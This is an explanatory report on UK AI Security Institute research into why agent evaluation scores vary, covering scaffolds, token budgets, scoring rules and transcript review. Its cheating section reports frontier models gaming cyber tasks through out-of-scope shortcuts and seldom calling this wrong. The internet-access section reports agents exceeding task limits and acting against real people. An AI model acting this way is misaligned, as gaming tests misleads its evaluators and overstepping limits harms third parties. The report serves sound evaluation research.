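# UK AI Security Institute research on the reliability of agent evaluations

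## What an agent evaluation measures and where its result can vary

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the United Kingdom's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, and AISI dates its launch to the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. Its staff test leading AI models, often before the developers release them, and share the results with policymakers and the developers. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to its *About* page.

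Much of this testing concerns agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. In an agent evaluation, testers give the agent a set of tasks and let it work without help. Testers usually report a pass rate, the share of runs that solve their task, averaged over the set. A run is one independent attempt from a fresh start (papers also call it a trajectory, a sample or an epoch). Two testers can get different pass rates for the same model on the same tasks, and AISI has published a series of papers and posts on why.

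Much of that work comes from its Science of Evaluation team. AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, describes the team's field as having no consensus on methods or vocabulary, immature tools, and haphazard data analysis. The team stress-tests the claims and experiments behind AISI's own results, builds tools that other evaluators can use, and runs experiments to test whether common practices are sound. It also aims to comment independently on the measurements that other organisations publish.

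A government tester has particular reasons to want scores that others can reproduce and compare. AISI tests successive models to track how capabilities change, and a rise in score from one model to the next is informative only if the rest of the test stayed the same. It also wants to define capability thresholds, the levels of ability that should trigger protective measures, and to decide in advance which results would count as crossing them. If a different but equally sensible test could have put the same model on the other side of a threshold, the threshold does little to help decide whether those measures are needed. A developer that receives a worrying result a few weeks before a release will also want to check it.

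### What AISI wrote in 2024

AISI described its early approach in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024. It meant the post to start a conversation rather than give firm recommendations, and thought the science was not mature enough for independent tests to certify a system as safe.

At that time AISI treated agent evaluations as one branch of automated testing, which it used alongside expert red-teaming (specialists probing a model by hand) and studies of how much a model helps human users. It warned against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone, and intended them to indicate where to apply slower methods. It therefore planned its testing in tiers, from automated tests that take a few days to expert red-teaming and human studies that can take several weeks.

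Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. AISI's post lists several methods, including prompt engineering, changes to model settings, extra training, the removal of safeguards, and better software around the model. AISI said it was a long way from being able to claim it had found the most a model can do. Elicitation can also inflate a score if testers tune the agent on the same tasks they later use to test it, so AISI kept separate tasks for tuning and testing.

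Because testing windows were short, AISI wrote down its methods, scoring rules and the expected form of its results before it received a model. This preregistration left out the final prompts, set-up and model settings, because the testers could only tune those once they had the model. These choices are also among those that most plausibly affect a score. AISI said it did not know how much tuning each model should get when time was short, or how unequal tuning would affect comparisons between models.

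AISI's *Science of Evaluations* page and AISI's *Blog* list what followed. The main publications on evaluation methods are:

- 3 December 2024: *Long-Form Tasks*, on evaluating scientific assistants.
- 12 May 2025: *HiBayES*, on statistical modelling of evaluation results.
- 9 July 2025: *LLM judges on trial*, on models that grade other models' answers.
- 16 July 2025: *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*.
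- 10 October 2025: *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, with a longer case study.
- 25 February 2026: *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*.
- March 2026: *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the company Irregular.
- June 2026: a paper by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*.
- About the start of July 2026: *More compute, more capability*.
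- 21 July 2026: *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*.
- Between July and September 2026: *Optimal stopping*, on when to stop repeating a test.
- October 2026: *Transect*, on a tool for following an agent's work.

### One task, from prompt to score

AISI's October 2025 case study, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, has enough detail to follow an evaluation from beginning to end. AISI ran each of nine models ten times on each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), for a total of 6,390 runs. A CTF is a security exercise that a player solves by finding a hidden string, the flag, in a practice system.

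AISI keeps the real tasks private but wrote a few sample tasks. In one, the agent must get the flag from a remote machine that it cannot log in to. It has the source code for a network service that listens on port 8421 of that machine, and it must get the flag by communicating with that service. The prompt for another sample task consists of a one-line riddle and the format of the flag. The agent works from a sandbox, an isolated Linux machine with access to a short list of approved websites. Errors in this environment can raise or lower the score. For example, no agent can solve the task if the service fails to start, but almost any agent can if someone has left the flag in a readable file.

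Next, the testers choose a model and its settings. AISI set reasoning to "high" where a model had that setting, and allowed 4,096 tokens (word pieces) of reasoning per message. A different reasoning setting, or a developer's filter that blocks security questions, can change the result even though the model's name stays the same.

**The scaffold.** A language model by itself only produces text. The scaffold is the program around it that prompts it, runs its tool calls and manages its memory. AISI used a common design called ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The design comes from Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*. They started from an agent that at step $t$ has a context made of everything it has observed and done so far,

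$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

and chooses its next action $a_t$ from a set $A$ of things it can do to its environment. They then enlarged the set to $\hat{A} = A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language. An action from $L$ is a "thought". It has no effect on the environment and returns no observation, but it joins the context, $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, and so influences what the model does next. A thought might be a plan, a note on progress, or a reason to try another search.

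The experiments in that paper show how much a scaffold can affect a score. The researchers tested the same model, PaLM-540B, in three setups on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages. The model answered 25.7% correctly when it acted without writing thoughts, 27.4% with ReAct, and 35.1% with ReAct plus a fallback. If ReAct had no answer after seven steps, the fallback took a majority vote over separately sampled chains of reasoning.

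In AISI's version, a 144-word system message describes the machine and the tools and tells the model to work without user input. A second message contains the task. The model's reply can include hidden reasoning, visible commentary and a tool call. The scaffold runs the call, adds the output to the conversation and prompts the model again with the earlier messages but not the earlier hidden reasoning. If a reply contains no tool call, the scaffold adds a message telling the model to continue. The wording of these messages and the rule for what stays in the conversation can affect whether a model keeps working or gives up. In the documentation for AISI's *ReAct Agent*, the developers recommend this simple loop as the baseline for judging more complex agents, partly because it is hard to beat across varied tasks.

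AISI ran the tests in Inspect, evaluation software that it released as open source in 2024 and now develops with Meridian Labs. According to the documentation for AISI's *Inspect*, an evaluation has a dataset (the tasks and their correct answers), a solver (whatever produces an answer, here the scaffold with its model and tools) and a scorer. Because these are defined together in code, another tester can rerun the same evaluation on a different developer's model. AISI says it designed Inspect to make evaluations reproducible and comparable across providers. The version of the software still matters. For example, AISI's *Changelog* (2026) records a change on 31 October to how Inspect handles certain agents that run inside the sandbox. When one of them reaches its own limit, Inspect now stops only that agent instead of the whole run.

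The agents in the case study had a Python tool, a command line, a disassembler and a decompiler (two programs for reading compiled software), and a tool for submitting the flag. Without the decompiler, an agent might fail a task it could otherwise solve.

A run ended when the agent submitted the correct flag, filled its context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) or used up its budget of 2.5 million tokens. Inspect also lets testers limit time, messages, model calls and cost. An agent that hits a limit still gets a score, which is nearly always "incorrect" according to AISI's *Setting Limits* documentation. An agent stopped one command short of the flag therefore counts the same in the pass rate as one that never understood the task.

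Evaluators also choose what counts towards a limit. Inspect can count all tokens, only the ones the model writes, or a weighted mix. For agents the difference can be large, because the scaffold sends the growing conversation back to the model at every step, so most of the tokens in a long run may be earlier text that the model is rereading. Two laboratories that both report a limit of 500,000 tokens may therefore have allowed quite different amounts of work. A limit on clock time also counts the time an agent spends waiting for an overloaded model service, so Inspect has a separate limit on working time.

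**Submissions and scoring.** AISI let the agents submit an unlimited number of flags within a run. Inspect's ReAct agent allows one submission by default, and the examples in its documentation allow three. An agent that is told its answer was wrong and can try again will solve some tasks that it would fail with a single submission.

A CTF scorer can simply check whether the submitted answer contains the correct flag, as in Inspect's own example. This requires no judgement, but the score doesn't reflect how the agent obtained the flag. A second model often grades open-ended answers, and its mistakes also affect the score.

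Testers must also decide how to treat runs that break. AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four tasks. The agent gets the first right and the second wrong, scoring crashes on the third, and the grader returns an unreadable verdict on the fourth. Inspect excludes the last two and reports an accuracy of one half. If the third run had instead crashed while the agent was still working, and the testers had chosen to score unfinished work, it would probably have counted as a failure, lowering the accuracy to one third.

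A model can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, so AISI ran each task ten times. By default, Inspect averages the runs of each task and then averages across tasks, as Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* explains, so each task has equal weight however many runs it had. The headline figure in AISI's case study was instead the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten runs. A task solved in only one of its ten runs counts as 1 towards that share but as 0.1 towards an average pass rate. Readers comparing two published scores need to know which measure each one uses.

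### Chance, set-up and faults

These influences do not all call for the same remedy, and it helps to separate three problems.

Chance variation is the difference in results when testers rerun the same set-up. An agent that solves a task half the time will solve it three times or fewer in about one in six batches of ten runs. More runs reduce the resulting error, and statistical methods can estimate how much remains.

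An agent's score depends on the set-up, so another reasonable set-up can give a different score. If an agent solves 40% of tasks with one token budget and 55% with a larger one, both scores are correct for their own conditions, and more runs would not remove the difference. Which score matters depends on the question being asked. In February 2026 AISI published practices agreed among an international network of government evaluators, who distinguished tests of a model's best-case performance from tests of its performance in expected real-world use. They also wanted each evaluation reported separately, with an account of the elicitation used. Without that account, a reader cannot tell whether a gap between two scores comes from the models or from the testing.

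A measurement is invalid when the score reflects a fault or a shortcut instead of the ability the testers wanted to measure. This is the most awkward of the three problems because an invalid score can be perfectly reproducible. For example, every tester who runs a task with a missing file will get the same zero. A score can also be too high, when an agent finds the flag without doing the security work the task was supposed to require. Testers can't detect either error from the pass rate alone, so AISI reads transcripts, the full records of runs with the model's messages, tool calls and tool outputs. In *Beyond Pass/Fail*, a July 2025 talk, Ududec said AISI uses transcripts for two purposes, one of which is to detect task faults that distort capability estimates.

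The line between a set-up effect and an invalid measurement depends on what the testers want to claim. One model in the cyber tests refused to attempt the task in at least 30% of its runs. Those failures are valid evidence of how the model responds to an ordinary user who asks for help with an attack, but they are not evidence of what it could do for someone who had got around its refusals. AISI concluded that it could not comment on whether the model could solve the tasks it had refused to attempt.

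## How scaffolds, tools and faulty tasks change the score

AISI's October 2025 case study found problems with more than one model, including the one that refused many of its cyber tasks. AISI anonymised the models as A1 to A4 for one developer and B1 to B5 for another, from oldest to newest. The developers released them between February 2024 and May 2025. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the 71 tasks at least once in ten runs, two to four times as many as the models from early 2024. AISI wanted to know whether faults in the testing had distorted these figures.

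### Failures that said little about skill

AISI's staff first read failed runs from ten tasks and noted anything that suggested a bug or a badly set-up agent. They then used software to count messages and tool calls across all 6,390 transcripts. Finally, they looked for particular behaviours, using keyword searches and a second language model, GPT-4.1, as a classifier. They ran the classifier on one message at a time to check whether the message contained a given statement, such as "The task can't be solved with the information provided", or an equivalent. AISI had first tried whole transcripts, but single messages produced more reliable labels.

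The main rates have different denominators, so they can't be ranked against each other:

| Behaviour | What AISI counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | Runs containing a stock refusal phrase | B4 30%, B5 10% |
| Provider's policy flag | Runs containing a usage-policy flag | B5 31% |
| Giving up, or asking the user for help | Messages in ten unsolved tasks | B1, B2 and B3: 20–60% |
| Not calling a tool | All of the model's messages | B1, B2 and B3: more than 25% |

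About 30% of B4's transcripts ran to some 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in them were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered this refusal into the tool for submitting flags, and the scaffold treated it as a wrong answer and prompted the model again. Over 710 runs, B4 called that tool 60,000 times, or about 85 times per run. B5's problem came partly from outside the model, because a provider's filter can block a request that the model would have answered.

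B1, B2 and B3 often gave up by declaring a task impossible, asking for more information, or writing instructions for a user who did not exist. In one message, B2 thanked the user for taking part and said goodbye. The scaffold's prompts to continue then use up tokens and fill the context window, which AISI thought might make the model's later work worse. Nothing happens on the test machine, either, when a model writes about a command without calling the tool. In its shorter summary, AISI reported tool-call rates below 50% for two agents.

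None of these checks would have been enough alone. B4, the model that refused most, had a nearly perfect tool-call rate because it refused through a tool. The classifier, which covered only ten solved and ten unsolved tasks, barely flagged B5, but the keyword search found B5's refusals. A3 and A4 hardly used their reasoning mode although AISI had set it to "high", so a reported setting may not describe what the model did.

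AISI ran every model in the same ReAct scaffold, so the study can't separate a model's general habits from its reaction to that scaffold's messages. AISI thought different wording might have raised the tool-call rates of B1 to B3, but did not test this. The transcripts also don't show how many more tasks those models would have solved with higher rates. A model that gave up might have succeeded by continuing, or it might have lacked the skill to go on. AISI was more definite about B4, which it thought might have achieved a much higher pass rate.

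Based on the study, AISI recommended that evaluators look for evidence against their own results, check them by more than one method, and publish the findings from those checks.

### The elicitation protocol

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which AISI published in July 2025, describes how AISI teams test whether a model would do better under different conditions. The protocol is a checklist that the Science of Evaluation team developed over two months so that all of AISI's teams would run these experiments in the same way.

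An experiment starts with a baseline, a chosen method of analysis and a small pilot study. Researchers guard against leaks between the tasks they tune on and the tasks they test on. Next on the checklist is elicitation, in which researchers find and fix gross failures, check that the agent is using its tools properly, and work through prompting techniques that might help. This step should catch failures such as B4's repeated refusals. Researchers record both the changes that helped and those that didn't, in a common format, so that colleagues don't repeat failed attempts.

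AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would. Effects that large could reverse a comparison between two models if one is tuned more than the other. AISI also acknowledges that current elicitation methods are inconsistent and often transfer poorly from one model or task to another. Using one scaffold for every model therefore favours the models that happen to suit it, but tuning a scaffold for each model makes the scores depend on how much work went into each scaffold.

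Choosing an elicitation method is easier when testers have a particular user in mind. AISI suggests matching elicitation to attackers with different levels of skill, expertise and computing resources. A result from an elaborate scaffold is weak evidence of what a novice could do with a simple prompt.

### Whether rankings hold across scaffolds

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of scaffold matters when testers rank models. They used 29,923 existing runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent tests. The runs covered nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), 13 scaffolds and 54 models, with one model at two reasoning settings counted as two.

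Their method splits the variance in results into parts. Some comes from lasting differences between models, $V_{\text{model}}$. Some arises because particular tasks suit particular models, $V_{\text{task}}$, or because particular scaffolds do, $V_{\text{scaffold}}$. The remainder is $V_{\text{rest}}$. With $t$ tasks and $s$ scaffolds, the reliability $R$ of a model ranking is

$$R = \frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}} + \dfrac{V_{\text{task}}}{t} + \dfrac{V_{\text{scaffold}}}{s} + \dfrac{V_{\text{rest}}}{ts}}.$$

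A value near 1 means the ranking mostly reflects lasting differences between the models. The formula omits the effect of a scaffold that helps every model equally, because that effect does not change the ranking.

Adding tasks shrinks the terms divided by $t$ but doesn't change $V_{\text{scaffold}}/s$, so $R$ can't exceed $V_{\text{model}}/(V_{\text{model}} + V_{\text{scaffold}}/s)$. If $V_{\text{scaffold}}$ is as large as $V_{\text{model}}$, this limit is 0.5 with one scaffold and 0.8 with four.

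Rankings of fixed model-scaffold pairs were much more reliable than rankings of the underlying models. Across the nine benchmarks, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for the pairs and between 0.148 and 0.841 for the models. The researchers also estimated how closely rankings of the same models on the same tasks would agree under two different scaffolds. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published research. Adding infinitely many tasks would have raised the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10, and on Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153.

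These estimates have wide ranges because six of the nine benchmarks had only two scaffolds and the other three had three. The 95% interval for agreement runs from 0.004 to 0.577 on Online-Mind2Web and from 0.631 to 0.947 on CORE-Bench Hard. These intervals don't overlap, which is good evidence that some benchmarks are more sensitive to the scaffold than others. None of the nine is a CTF suite, so these results don't measure how sensitive AISI's cyber tasks are.

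The argument still applies to AISI's case study. Ten runs on each of 71 tasks may give a dependable ranking of nine models inside one ReAct scaffold, but ten more runs, or another 71 tasks, would add little evidence about their order in a different one. Hardy and colleagues advise evaluators to use several scaffolds when making claims about the model, and to treat the scaffold as part of the system when measuring how a deployed product performs. They also found that absolute scores were less reliable than rankings on every benchmark. This matters for a government tester because a capability threshold depends on the absolute score.

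### Faulty tasks and weak scorers

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025), whose co-authors include Ududec and Harry Coppock of AISI, sets out two conditions that a benchmark should meet. An agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. The scorer should report success if and only if the agent has solved the task. If either condition fails, the score can be too high or too low, even with a well-chosen scaffold.

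False failures often come from the environment. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts* describes agents on the InterCode benchmark trying to use software packages that the testers had not installed. Adding the packages raised GPT-4o's solve rate from 68.6% to 78%. GPT-4o is an old model, but a missing package would hold back a newer one in the same way.

Zhu and colleagues found that the scorer for τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, accepted empty responses as correct on the tasks that are impossible by design. An agent that did nothing therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks. They turned their findings into a checklist for people who build benchmarks. Applying it to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33%.

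The international network of government evaluators studied similar problems in a joint exercise on agents. AISI announced the exercise in July 2025, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it at length. The nine participants cared more about the method than about the models' scores. AISI led the cybersecurity strand, which included analyses of changes to the prompt and of bugs in the virtual machines where the agents worked. AISI said the exercise emphasised method because earlier exercises had shown that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

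The other strand, which Singapore led, tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. Some of the public datasets used a language model to imitate the agent's tools, so the same tool call could return different outputs. The testers wrote the tools by hand instead, which gave every agent the same conditions but made the test less realistic. On harmless but ambiguous tasks, an agent failed if it did something harmful, refused the task or could not use its tools, so a low "safety" score might reflect any of these failures.

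The network, abbreviated NAAIMES, has since published guidance (2026), but it leaves scaffold design and sandbox set-up to other documents, including the paper by Zhu and colleagues.

**Cheating.** An agent can also produce a false pass by its own actions. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, defines cheating as reaching the goal through a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. The label doesn't imply an intention to deceive. Every model that AISI tested for this attempted it in some of its cyber runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the rates from AISI's chart:

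| Model | Runs with a detected attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These figures include all detected attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded, and AISI treats them as lower bounds because its monitoring model may have missed some. It found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat. If all of GPT-5.4's detected attempts had succeeded and been counted as passes, and none of those runs would have solved the task legitimately, its average pass rate would have been about 14 percentage points too high.

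AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations, and to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated successfully in the results it reports. That assurance depends on the quality of the review. AISI can't rely on the models' own accounts, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when asked, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. The extra checking also slows testing. In the worst case, cheating can leave testers without a usable result, and AISI says it significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a nonprofit evaluator.

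In one of AISI's own cyber evaluations, a configuration mistake made the task impossible. An honest agent would have failed regardless of its ability. The agent AISI tested kept trying to cheat, so the task could also have produced a false pass.

### Making transcript review repeatable

Evaluators found most of these faults by reading transcripts, but two people reading thousands of pages may notice different things. AISI built Inspect Scout with Meridian Labs so that evaluators can run the same checks on every transcript. Each check, called a scanner, is a function that takes part of a transcript and returns a label or a number. Ready-made scanners check for refusals, calls to unavailable tools, and signs that a model has identified the task as a test.

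AISI advises evaluators to read some transcripts themselves before they design a scanner, and then compare a sample of its labels with the correct answers. One person can supply those answers when the question is factual, such as whether the agent wrote valid code. Judging whether an output was harmful may take several people.

Separate labels are not enough for longer runs. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) built Transect, a tool on top of Scout that places such a run on a single timeline. Their paper, *Transect*, describes a run in which a Claude Opus 4.7 agent had to write a machine-learning paper. The agent delegated to sub-agents 79 times, and the run generated about 13 million tokens, 89% of them in the sub-agents' work. Evaluators write one configuration for a family of tests, which gives the task background and defines the behaviours they care about, and reuse it for each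 run. Some scanners extract recorded facts, such as token use, without calling a model. Others use one or more judge models to label what the agent was doing.

Transect stores the judges' settings and individual answers, and links each label to its place in the transcript. A second evaluator can then inspect the original labels without rerunning the judges, which may produce different labels.

Pilditch and colleagues point out that judges can agree on a label and still be wrong, so establishing accuracy requires a comparison with something like an expert's validated judgement. Small error rates can badly distort results when the behaviour is rare. Suppose agents refuse in 2% of runs, and a judge catches 90% of the refusals but wrongly flags 5% of the other runs. The measured refusal rate would be 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of the flags would be false alarms. NIST, the US standards agency,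 found that reviewer models did best when they had concrete examples of what to flag and what to leave alone. It still expects evaluators to combine these models with manual inspection.

### The change in internet access

A recent change to AISI's own tests raises the same questions about tools and comparability. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in a cyber evaluation had gone outside the limits of their task and acted against real people. AISI had given them open internet access, because a capable human attacker would have it, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume, with tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring of runs, and changes to the design of the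 evaluations and their environments.

Each of these changes could affect a score. An agent with less web access may fail a task it would have solved in July because it can't look up documentation or download a program it needs. The restrictions may also prevent some false passes. If a monitor stops a run, the testers have to decide whether to count it as a failure. Redesigned tasks may be easier or harder than the old ones. There is also no single earlier standard for comparison, since the agents in the 2025 case study could reach only a short list of approved websites.

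Later scores are therefore not directly comparable with earlier ones unless AISI measures the effect of the new conditions. It could do this by running some of the same models under both the old and new rules, though the old rules may now be too unsafe for the riskiest tests. AISI has made this kind of comparison before. In the exercise that led to the incident, it tested seven models on both an existing cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) and a new one, with 122 runs in total, or about nine for each model on each range.

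## How token budgets and repeated attempts change the score

In its October 2025 case study, AISI stopped each agent after 2.5 million tokens. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, a company with its own private cyber evaluations, reported that limits of about this size could hide much of what newer models can do. Each ran part of its own task set on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 agent steps (turns). Runs this long overflow a model's context window, so both used scaffolds that condense the earlier history.

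Success rates kept rising with the token budget, and newer models gained more than older ones. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. Going from 25 million to 50 million tokens therefore raises the success rate about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million, but uses 25 times as many extra tokens.

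A single run cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60, but repeated runs add up. At $10 a run, ten runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $7,100 for one model. Irregular proposed tracking the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high when the budget is too small for many runs to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible place to stop if money is short, but the success rate may still be rising there.

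AISI said it had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely, and it could not fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. It had also tested only cyber tasks.

### A test across seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues looked for the same effect in other fields. They tested six models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They also reused AISI's results on its 71 CTFs and on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network.

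On the five main benchmarks, each model had five runs per task in each of two conditions. In one condition, the agent learned after every submission whether it was correct (on the medical benchmark, how many points it had earned). In the other, it learned only that its answer had been saved. Agents could submit up to 999 answers per run. Once the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary written by the model. When an agent submitted three or more answers in a row, a second model compared them and ended the run if they were equivalent.

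The researchers did not need separate runs for each budget. They recorded when each long run first succeeded, and worked out from that what a smaller budget would have shown. Let $s_i$ be the final score of run $i$, which on most of the benchmarks is 1 if any submission was correct and 0 otherwise. Let $\kappa_i$ be the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. The average score of $N$ runs at budget $t$ is then

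$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t),$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$ is 1 if the run got there within the budget and 0 if it did not. Suppose three runs succeed after 0.4 million, 3 million and 12 million tokens, and a fourth never does. The score is 25% at a budget of 1 million tokens, 50% at 10 million and 75% at 50 million. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the score there is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

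*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses the same approach for security agents, with money as the main limit, and its agents have no information about their budget. This matters because an agent that expects to stop soon may work differently from one that expects to continue, as METR pointed out in a July 2026 note on capability metrics. If so, the early part of a long run is a poor guide to a short run. METR did not know how large this effect is in practice.

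### How much the larger budgets added

McFadyen and colleagues compared their largest budget with the budget typical of published tests. The last column below shows each gain divided by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1M | 10M | 11.7 | 11.7 |
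| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16M | 30M | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench seems small, but the token budget there grew by less than half. All six models tested on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million tokens, as were all ten tested on the CTFs. HealthBench scores barely changed, although the budget grew more than 600-fold.

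The FrontierMath result is weaker than it looks. It covers twelve tasks, each worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is about one and a half tasks. The variation between models was nearly as large as the average gain, and the newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training.

In its July 2026 post, AISI reported a much larger gain for software, with performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro improving by about 25% when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. AISI did not say whether it meant percentage points or a relative increase. The two results differ mainly in their starting budgets. Published tests typically stop at between 0.9 million and 7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench, and between 0.5 million and 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. The table measures gains from the top of those ranges, while the July figure starts near the bottom. A laboratory that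 stops its agents at 1 million tokens would therefore miss much of the improvement available on these benchmarks, though it would miss very little on SWE-Bench Pro if it allowed 16 million.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can have a higher curve because it solves tasks that no earlier model could, solves the same tasks more often, or needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how many output tokens it needs to solve them.

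Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. They were also more reliable on every benchmark except HealthBench, and more efficient on four of the six. On the CTFs, the estimated chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach rose by about 49 percentage points between the oldest model, o3 from April 2025, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026. Reliability rose by about 22 points. The tokens needed per solved task fell to roughly a quarter of o3's level, or to about 40% on the 27 tasks that every model could solve.

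These averages hide some declines. According to AISI's July post, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some models now keep improving at budgets larger than any they used per task in training, which may explain why recent models gain so much from large budgets. If Tillman is right, testers can't assume that a model's gains will stop at the budgets its developer trained it with. Tillman expects this to make evaluations of dangerous capabilities much harder.

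### What happens to time horizons

A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. AISI estimated that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon on its CTFs from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The token budget also affects how fast AI cyber capabilities appear to improve. Using 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI had earlier estimated that the cyber horizon doubled every 4.7 months. For models released in the year before the July post, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A slope 60% steeper would, for example, shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months.

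According to AISI, a fixed token budget cuts off long tasks first because they need more tokens. AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 CTFs and 211 of METR's software tasks, and found that the tokens needed rose roughly in line with human working time. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens finished The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. This rough guide is steeper than AISI's fitted trend, in which a task 60 times as long needs at most about 60 times as many tokens.

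Redwood Research argues in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that models may use more tokens because they are completing larger tasks, which is different from using more tokens on the same task. The horizon is higher at 50 million tokens partly because models have enough tokens to finish long tasks.

A small token budget can keep an easy set of tasks useful for comparing models, even though it understates what the models can do. METR's note quotes AISI as saying that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were so high that it could not calculate time horizons. Such high success rates are also a reason for caution about the 14-hour figure, because a horizon is hard to estimate when a model fails few of the available tasks.

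### Several answers in one run

Allowing more than one submission raised the score on all five main benchmarks. Averaged over the two feedback conditions, the gain from the first submission to the best result was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, at 17.3 points, and smallest on FrontierMath, at 6.4. SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench each gained about 14 points, and TerminalBench about 10.

Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where extra submissions added 25.2 points if the agent learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 if it didn't learn this. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions because an agent could have guessed the answers. Feedback also helped significantly on SWE-Bench Pro, but had no clear effect on the overall success rate for the other three benchmarks. On FrontierMath and HealthBench, three submissions gave 90% of the total gain,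 though the limit was 999.

Whether a tester should give this feedback depends on whether it would be available in real use. Someone attacking a computer system usually finds out whether the attack worked, and a programmer can run tests. A patient who asks a medical question has no such check, so a score that relies on one would overstate how useful the model is to that patient.

The scoring rule raises a similar problem even without feedback. A run counted as a success if any submission was correct, even if the agent later replaced it with a wrong answer. When McFadyen and colleagues rescored the no-feedback runs by the first or last submission alone, most results fell. HealthBench fell the most, because models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. The researchers report no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept a correct answer once they had it. This must refer to scoring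 by the last submission, since extra submissions without feedback raised the SWE-Bench Pro score by 12.7 points. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

### One long run or ten short ones

Testers can also divide a budget among several independent runs. Evaluators write pass@k for the chance that at least one of $k$ independent runs solves the task. If each run succeeds with probability $p$, then

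$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

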